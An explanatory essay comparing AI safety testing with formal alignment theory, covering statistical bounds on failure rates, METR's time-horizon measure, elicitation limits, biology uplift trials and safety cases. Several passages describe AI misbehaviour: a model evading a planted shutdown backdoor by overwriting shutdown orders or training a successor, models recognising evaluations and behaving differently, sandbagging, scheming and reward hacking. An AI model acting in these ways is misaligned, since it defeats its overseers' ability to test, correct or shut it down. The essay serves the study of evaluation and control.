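# Testing AI Systems and Proving Theorems about Alignment: Two Research Methods Compared

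## Three research methods and how each finds its mistakes

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems pursue goals nobody intended. Much of the field is experimental. Researchers give a trained model tasks, or attack it, and record what happens. A smaller part is mathematical, and researchers in it try to define the properties they want from an AI system precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

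A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when the testers help it to do its best. This help is called elicitation, and it includes careful prompting, software tools and sometimes extra training. A typical evaluation tests whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a computer network without human guidance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, focuses its misuse work on chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence. It warns that outsiders may later unlock new abilities in a model by finding better elicitation methods or releasing new software for running models as agents. A model that fails a task today may therefore pass it next year, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

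Safeguard testing checks whether a determined person can get dangerous help from a model despite the measures meant to prevent it. Those measures include training the model to refuse and filtering what it reads or writes. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines them as technical interventions by developers, and offers five principles as a step-by-step plan for evaluating them. The usual method is red teaming, in which developers pay or invite people to try to make a safeguard fail, so that they can find its weaknesses. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats this work as a separate task from capability evaluation. The two need different attitudes, because a capability tester wants the model to succeed and a red teamer wants the safeguard to fail.

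An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers or users intend. In formal alignment theory, researchers define this property, or part of it, mathematically, and then prove or refute claims about it. For instance, they might ask whether a person who can check only small pieces of a much more capable system's work could set rules under which honesty is that system's best strategy. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, justifies such work on the grounds that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as observations.

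### Feedback and validation

A feedback loop here means the process of finding out that a claim is wrong, including the time and money it takes. For a safeguard, this loop can be very short. A red teamer can disprove the claim that a filter blocks every request for a nerve agent recipe by getting a single request through.

Mathematical mistakes can last longer. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues argued that for certain classes of model, a builder can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) that nobody can feasibly detect, provided some well-known cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. About three years later, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025) that Gunn, Christ and Vafa had recently pointed out technical issues with the paper, and he thought the situation needed further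 work. Finding these issues required specialists with the time and inclination to reread a difficult argument.

The methods also differ in their validation criterion, the standard by which researchers accept a result. A theorem needs a correct proof, which other mathematicians can follow line by line. The standard for tests is looser and has more parts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists three requirements for inferring a model's behaviour in use from a safety test. The test needs enough trials to separate a signal from noise, its inputs must represent those the model will meet in use, and the model's good conduct must extend beyond the prompts in the test. A correct count of passes and failures does not by itself meet any of these requirements.

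### Three kinds of claim

The methods also differ in the kind of claim they can support. A claim that something can happen needs only one good example. If a model writes a working exploit, and does so again when the testers repeat the procedure, it can write working exploits. Kaur calculates that if the procedure has a probability ε of falsely reporting a dangerous output, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, or by 100 for an error rate of 1%. Finding no dangerous output barely changes those odds, however many prompts the testers try, because a model that produces such output only in rare circumstances would usually pass too.

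To support a claim that a behavior occurs no more than a certain fraction of the time, researchers need many trials and some assumptions about how those trials relate to each other and to the model's later use. Developers who want to reassure the public usually need a claim of this kind or a stronger one, since few people doubt that a large model can be made to misbehave somehow.

A typical theorem has the form "if these premises hold, this never happens." A proof can establish that for all possible inputs at once, which testing cannot do when there are too many inputs to try. However, the conclusion is only guaranteed if the premises hold, and they may not hold for a real system.

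### The rule of three

Claims about frequency rest on a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no influence on the next. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound at 95% confidence, find the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996.

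For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 independent trials and no failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of endoscopic operations. A surgeon with 300 patients and no deaths has shown only that the risk of death is probably below 1%.

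The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 0.1% or higher, a run of 3,000 trials without a failure would happen at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe, which would also depend on what one believed before the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even the exact version of this interval is correct only up to a confidence level that the user picks. It adds that when harmful outputs are rare, sampling often yields a lower bound of zero, which is useless because it is true of any system.

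Kaur does the calculation for several failure rates. The last column below is for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Trials needed before a clean run has less than a 5% chance | Chance that 520 trials come out clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

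The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Suites of this size are large enough for harms that occur once in a hundred requests but far too small for harms that occur once in ten thousand. The rarer rates matter most when the harm is help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, and often they aren't. Test writers often produce prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant tends to refuse others from the same template. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. For families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three thousand prompts then carry roughly as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about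 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and prefers to model the dependence directly, but both approaches weaken the claim.

### When use does not resemble the test

The rule of three bounds the failure rate on inputs like those in the test. Applying the bound to the model's actual use requires assuming that this use resembles the test, which the trials cannot establish. For example, a model might fail on every request in some unusual encoding. If one test prompt in 100,000 uses that encoding, a run of 3,000 prompts will miss the problem about 97% of the time. The bound is still correct for the test, but it is useless to people who write only in that encoding, because every request they make will fail.

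Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that they differed substantially. On a measure based on shared vocabulary, benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison does not measure how closely the benchmarks resemble the real attacks they were designed to imitate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites similar evidence from deployment. In one medical setting, models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

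One remedy is to build the test from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which testers take the openings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next response, and audit the result. This brings the test much closer to ordinary use. The method is hardest to apply when the model uses software tools, because testers may have to rebuild the state of the files or websites the earlier model was working on.

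No such remedy fully deals with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that over the past year some advanced systems have shown that they can recognise evaluations and have changed their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, it may behave differently in use, and a larger sample only measures its test behaviour more precisely.

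An adversary defeats the premise more directly, by choosing the input. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 0.05%, which is below the bound from 3,000 clean trials, and that failure depends on the wording of the request. About five out of 10,000 ordinary requests will fail. An attacker who discovers one of those five wordings can keep sending it, with a failure rate close to 100%. The 0.05% average is still correct for requests drawn at random, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses them.

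*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The researchers trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train it. These opponents won more than 97% of their games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. They still lost to human amateurs, because they had learned only to steer the game into positions that KataGo mishandles. KataGo's record against strong conventional players would have given little warning of this weakness. A follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), studied three defences and produced a version of KataGo that never lost to the original attacker. This result covers only that attacker, and the paper still describes good worst-case performance in AI systems as an unsolved problem.

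Red teaming responds to this difficulty by including adversaries in the test, but this makes trials harder to count. On Kaur's analysis, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each in light of the last reply, has run only one trial. To repeat it, a different expert would have to start from scratch.

### What a theorem covers

A proof about all inputs is attractive for safety because it covers any input an attacker could choose. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists an adversary's worst-case prompt as one way a model that did well in training can later act unsafely. A suitable theorem would rule out that case and every other, but only within the theorem's own definitions.

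The backdoor paper illustrates the limit even if its proof is sound. Aaronson considers a beneficial use for a backdoor, in which developers plant a secret shutdown command that the model cannot find by examining its own weights, the numbers set by training. The theorem would establish that the command is undetectable, but not that it is irremovable. Without ever locating the backdoor, a model could surround itself with code that overwrites anything resembling a shutdown order, or train a successor that lacks the command. The definition of undetectability covers neither move, so the proof does not rule them out. Aaronson poses the open problem of how to define a backdoor that a model cannot remove without damaging its own abilities.

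Aaronson finds the same obstacle in a much more ambitious plan, which would use theorems about how a weak checker can verify the claims of a powerful and untrustworthy prover. These theorems require a mathematical statement for the checker to verify. Nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and Aaronson suggests that finding one is "like, 90% of the problem".

Not all theorems take the "never" form, either. AISI's alignment team expects that learning theory will usually guarantee success in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error tolerance. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as random, but in the team's worst case, a capable model strategically chooses where they occur. If the tolerance is one error in a million, the model could fail on the one decision that matters. A theorem of this kind therefore has the same weakness as a clean test run.

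### What can show a researcher to be wrong

Aaronson's interest in theorems came from a more general worry about the field. He spent most of his career on quantum computing before taking leave to work on safety at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he said that in his experience progress in any science had required experiments, a rigorous mathematical theory, or both. Quantum computing had progressed through theory, since researchers could prove theorems about large quantum computers that nobody had yet built. He had long thought that alignment research had neither. He feared that a field without feedback from reality could fall into "cult-like dynamics", in which the important problems are whatever its influential leaders call important.

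In the talk slides *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) summarized the requirement as "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". Either data or proofs can meet it. By then, more data was available. Aaronson thought language models such as GPT-3 posed no danger to the world, but researchers could use them to test whether safety measures worked.

By late 2025 he judged that the progress of the past few years had been "almost entirely empirical". Researchers had learned how to train models on human feedback, break their safeguards and look inside them, mostly through trial and error. He worried that a method supported only by experiments might stop working on a system far more capable than any that researchers had tested. He pointed out that every model a reputable company releases will have behaved well in testing, and that existing theorems have little bearing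 on how it will respond to prompts unlike those in its training. He admitted that he had no systematic answer, only a collection of problems where theory had helped or might help, including his own work on random neural networks.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), classifies research differently, by how people evaluate it rather than by the skills used to produce it. "Number-go-up" work succeeds if it improves a precise metric, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. In normal science, the questions are less tidy, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data or what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith counts mathematics and logic as normal science because the methods for checking a proof are strong and well established. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal checks are enough to evaluate the work, so people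 have to rely on thinking and arguing. His standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements persist for a very long time. Einstein's theory of relativity is conceptually deep but does not belong in this category, because others could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

Testing and theory each include some normal science and some conceptual research. Carlsmith counts both checking a proof about an AI system and running an experiment on a language model as normal science. But he counts several attempts to formalise agency, or reasoning under logical uncertainty, as conceptual research, although they are full of mathematics. A reader can verify each step of such work and still have no agreed way to decide whether the definition captures what "agent" ought to mean. Testing becomes conceptual when researchers build a safety case, the structured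 argument that a system is safe enough for some purpose. Carlsmith observes that a safety case has to combine many kinds of experimental evidence into one assessment of risk, and that no single experiment can check that step.

Aaronson and Carlsmith agree that proofs, like experiments, can expose mistakes, but Aaronson credits experiments with nearly all of the recent progress. Testing may have an advantage because researchers can run a model and discover within hours that a claim about it is false, while they have no comparable way to discover that a definition was poorly chosen. The usual comparison may also be unfair, because it sets the easy part of testing, checking whether the model completed the task, against the hard part of theory, checking whether the definition fits the world. It is unclear whether testing would still have an advantage if proofs were compared with scores, and definitions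 with the choice of what to test.

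## Measuring capability by the length of task a model completes

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed one of the best-known capability evaluations. The evaluation measures the length of task that an AI model can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what scores on existing benchmarks meant for the real world.

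Measuring tasks by how long they take people also puts very different models on one scale. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that there is no obvious way to compare scores across ordinary benchmarks. By METR's measure, he writes, GPT-2 managed tasks that took programmers about two seconds, while GPT-5 managed tasks that took them around three hours.

The main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. It describes task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. When AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

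### From tasks to a time horizon

METR begins by choosing tasks. Its January 2026 suite has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check whether it was completed successfully. The easiest, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One that takes about eight hours is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies without losing any of its functions. One of the hardest, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

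METR then pays contractors to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

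To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Staff choose and adjust the scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Programs and human reviewers check for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the probability of success p from the human time t:

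p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t))), or equivalently ln(p/(1 − p)) = β · log₂(h/t).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.386, so the 80% horizon is h / 2^(1.386/β).

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026 and estimated that the model's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at 4 hours. If 16 hours were the exact figure, the two horizons would be two doublings apart, and β would be 1.386/2, or about 0.69. With that slope, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

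| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Since 16 hours is only a minimum, suppose the true 50% horizon is 32 hours and the 80% horizon is still 4. The slope falls to 0.46, but the prediction for an eight-hour task rises only from 67% to 72%. The prediction for a 64-hour task nearly doubles, to 39%. The 50% horizon is therefore most uncertain for the strongest models, while predictions for tasks of a few hours vary less.

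On the same curve, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A time horizon therefore provides little information about rare failures.

A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when its estimated horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would help only with that last group.

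### How METR found its mistakes

Scoring a new model typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review suspicious runs. Researchers can therefore check a claim about one model on a fixed set of tasks fairly quickly, but mistakes in the tasks or the analysis have taken longer to find.

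In January 2026, ten months after publishing the method, METR replaced its original suite of tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack or the scoring had errors. The new suite changed the estimates for the same models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

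In March, METR was found to have misapplied regularization, a technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve to limited data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. It also warns that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models succeeded on more of the tasks in the suite.

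The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how sensitive these measurements had become to individual tasks. Lee reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR needs tasks on which the model often fails to locate the 50% point, and it had few left. By May, when METR added Mythos Preview, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

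Better measurements required longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to make. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that METR had to build much longer tasks. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

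METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended ones, some requiring judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow more than sixfold in the almost ten months between METR's last task suite and the new one, so a suite that is hard enough when work on it begins may be too easy by the time it is ready.

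Because METR publishes its data and code, outsiders can look for mistakes too. Nine days after the November update, the pseudonymous LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of how errors in the human times affect the results. METR had treated each task's human time as exactly known and ignored failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

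The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. METR may have introduced such an error by assigning more skilled people to the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data to check it.

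### Whether the tasks resemble real work

More careful timing cannot establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. People cite time horizons as evidence about how much work AI could take over, but METR's tasks differ from most work in ways that METR itself describes, several of which Nathan Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A computer must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of the tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much human work.

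That conclusion seems too strong, since a model that can debug a complex program over many steps has a useful ability. But METR's own research supports the concern behind it. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of with an automatic test. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons.

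METR's human times are probably longer than an expert would take in their own job, because its contractors start each task without an employee's background knowledge. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

In November 2026, Naam compared the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He found that AI reached 80% success on real research work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He calculated that benchmark-based estimates were 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

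These ratios compare company data with Naam's estimates rather than with METR's measurements. Naam derived the estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Some of the gap was also expected because, by Naam's account, METR already understood that an expert in a field might finish a task much faster than its contractors, perhaps ten times faster. If the difference is tenfold, other causes, including messier work and errors in the extrapolation, would account for the remaining factor of three or four.

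The choice of 80% also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length, enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve. The last two columns below come from placing each range at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing the logistic curve through both points.

| Month (2026) | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Rough 50% horizon | Rough 80% horizon |
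|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Two points constrain a curve only loosely, and both 80% figures lie well outside the measured ranges. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers gave the agents harder work. Even so, the same records could suggest rapid progress or near stagnation, depending on how reliable the work has to be.

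A single horizon also doesn't show how much success varies between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look complete but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. An automatic test can miss such mistakes unless its author anticipated them.

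Naam credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and real work and with trying to narrow it. His evidence is a strong reason not to read METR's time horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but a weaker reason not to use them to track how fast models improve at well-defined technical tasks.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that does worse in real research than on METR's tasks may be less useful than people hoped, but safety evaluators also have to worry about underestimating a model. If testers miss a dangerous capability, developers may release the model without enough protection.

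In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. One success is enough for a lower bound if the scoring is correct and the model hasn't cheated. For an upper bound, testers would have to rule out every way of eliciting the ability, including ways nobody has invented yet.

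Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with tests of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory a program has set aside. In the original tests, the model exploited only 5% of them. With a better scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result was far below the limit of the model's ability.

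Elicitation made much less difference when METR changed its testing software in January. On the original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software, probably because its scaffold and prompts suited them slightly better. On the new task suite, the estimated horizons were nearly the same under the old and new software. But METR compared two established setups, so the results don't show what a much better one might achieve.

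The 66 hours at the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is not an upper bound on its ability, because the interval reflects only how much the estimate might vary with other tasks and runs under METR's elicitation. A better scaffold could move the whole interval.

A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose that testers would miss a real ability with probability q, and that a model without the ability always fails. A failure then multiplies by q the odds that the model has the ability. If the odds were even beforehand and q is 0.2, the probability falls from 50% to about 17%. If q is 0.9, it falls only to about 47%. Barnett and Thiergart object that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's full ability, and so no good way to estimate q. Careful elicitation should lower q, but by an unknown amount.

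How much this matters depends on the threat. When the danger is human misuse, testers only have to find whatever an attacker could find. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough. The approach also depends on keeping the model's weights secret, because an attacker who steals them can experiment as freely as the testers did.

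When the danger is that the model acts against its developers' intentions, it is not enough for testers to outperform human attackers, because the model might make better use of its abilities than any tester has managed. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model to do the task well, but they need examples to train on, and they have none for an attack that no human has discovered.

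### Arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

Developers can still use failed tests in a safety case. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how this might work for scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

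P(unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

Since no factor can exceed 1, the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If there were good evidence that a model had at most a 2% chance of being able to scheme, the total risk would be at most 2%, whatever the model's goals. An inability argument is appealing because developers don't have to show that the model has good intentions. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment too young for a core argument to rest on those intentions.

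Balesni and colleagues describe two versions of this argument. The first, "scheming inability", is that the model understands its situation too poorly, or reasons too weakly, to scheme at all. The second, "harm inability", is that the model might try to scheme but could not cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to stop it. They say that many of the assumptions such arguments need had not been confidently satisfied.

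Some of those assumptions follow from Barnett and Thiergart's objections. The tests must cover the abilities a model would need to cause real harm, including by routes the testers might not have considered. Testers can make this easier by testing a skill that every plausible route requires, because a model without it could not complete any of them. The elicitation must also come close to the best that anyone could achieve while the safety case is in force.

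The model must also be trying to complete the tasks. This is a particular problem for a scheming inability argument, because a model capable of scheming might fail on purpose, so failure doesn't distinguish it from a harmless model. Developers therefore need separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, and they need it more as models get better at recognising evaluations.

Finally, the model's capabilities must fall far enough short of what would be dangerous. Suppose a harmful project would take experts 1,000 hours and a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The curve in the Mythos example predicts that the model would succeed less than 2% of the time. But that prediction extrapolates far beyond the tasks used to fit the curve, and a human accomplice might divide the project into shorter pieces. Even if the prediction is accurate, the model's horizon is only about six doublings short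 of 1,000 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, new models would close that gap in less than two years, and better elicitation could close part of it sooner for the existing model.

Many company safety policies rely on such a margin, on the assumption that testers will see weaker precursor abilities before dangerous ones appear and so have time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, so that a model becomes dangerous between two scheduled tests, or that both kinds of ability may appear together. Developers can reduce the risk from a small gap by testing more often, but they would have no warning period if both kinds appeared together.

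Once a model starts passing the tests, developers can no longer argue that it is incapable. For scheming, Balesni and colleagues' remaining core argument is that control measures would prevent an unacceptable outcome even if the model tried to get around them. Developers would have to support that claim by extensively red teaming the control measures.

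## Whether a high biology score means real help to a novice

A time horizon measures what a model can do by itself. Misuse also involves a person, so evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or 1.5-fold. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

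Measuring how much a model helps novices requires human participants and a comparison group without the model. Most biology evaluations have neither. They ask the model questions and compare its score with experts' scores, on the assumption that a model with expert knowledge could pass it on to a novice.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. They left out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge that ordinary virologists use, as a stand-in for knowledge that an attacker would want. Well over half of the questions include an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report*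 gives 279 questions for the full set, while Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives 322.

Each question on the test comes with four to ten statements, and an answer is marked correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. To set a human baseline, SecureBio gave about three dozen experts portions of the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22%.

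The format explains much of why the experts' score seems low. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. Someone flipping a coin for each statement would get all five right about 3% of the time.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. By late 2026, an OpenAI model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The 61% excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

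A novice might still be unable to use that knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this by giving VCT questions to people with no background in biology. With only the internet, the novices scored 5.1%, not far above guessing. With several leading models to consult, they scored 27.7%, which was 5.4 times as high and slightly above the experts' score. Only ten people took the written tests, each alternating between the two conditions, so the exact ratio is uncertain. On most of the study's benchmarks, the best model did better alone than the novices did with its help, which suggests they sometimes overruled good answers or failed to ask for them.

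The novices only had to choose the right statements on a screen, and nobody checked whether they could carry out an experiment.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory for four hours a day on five tasks that together model how a scientist would make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless and is routinely used in laboratories.

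Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. Those in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome would be completing the three core tasks.

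Four people in the model group did so (5.2%), and five in the internet group (6.6%).

| Outcome for novices | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions answered correctly (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |

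The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The model group did better in cell culture, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them, though hardly anyone reached the end.

### What nine completions can rule out

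There were only nine completions in total, so a few people could have changed the result. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the model greatly lowering the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. So the trial would probably have missed even a near doubling in the number of novices who finished.

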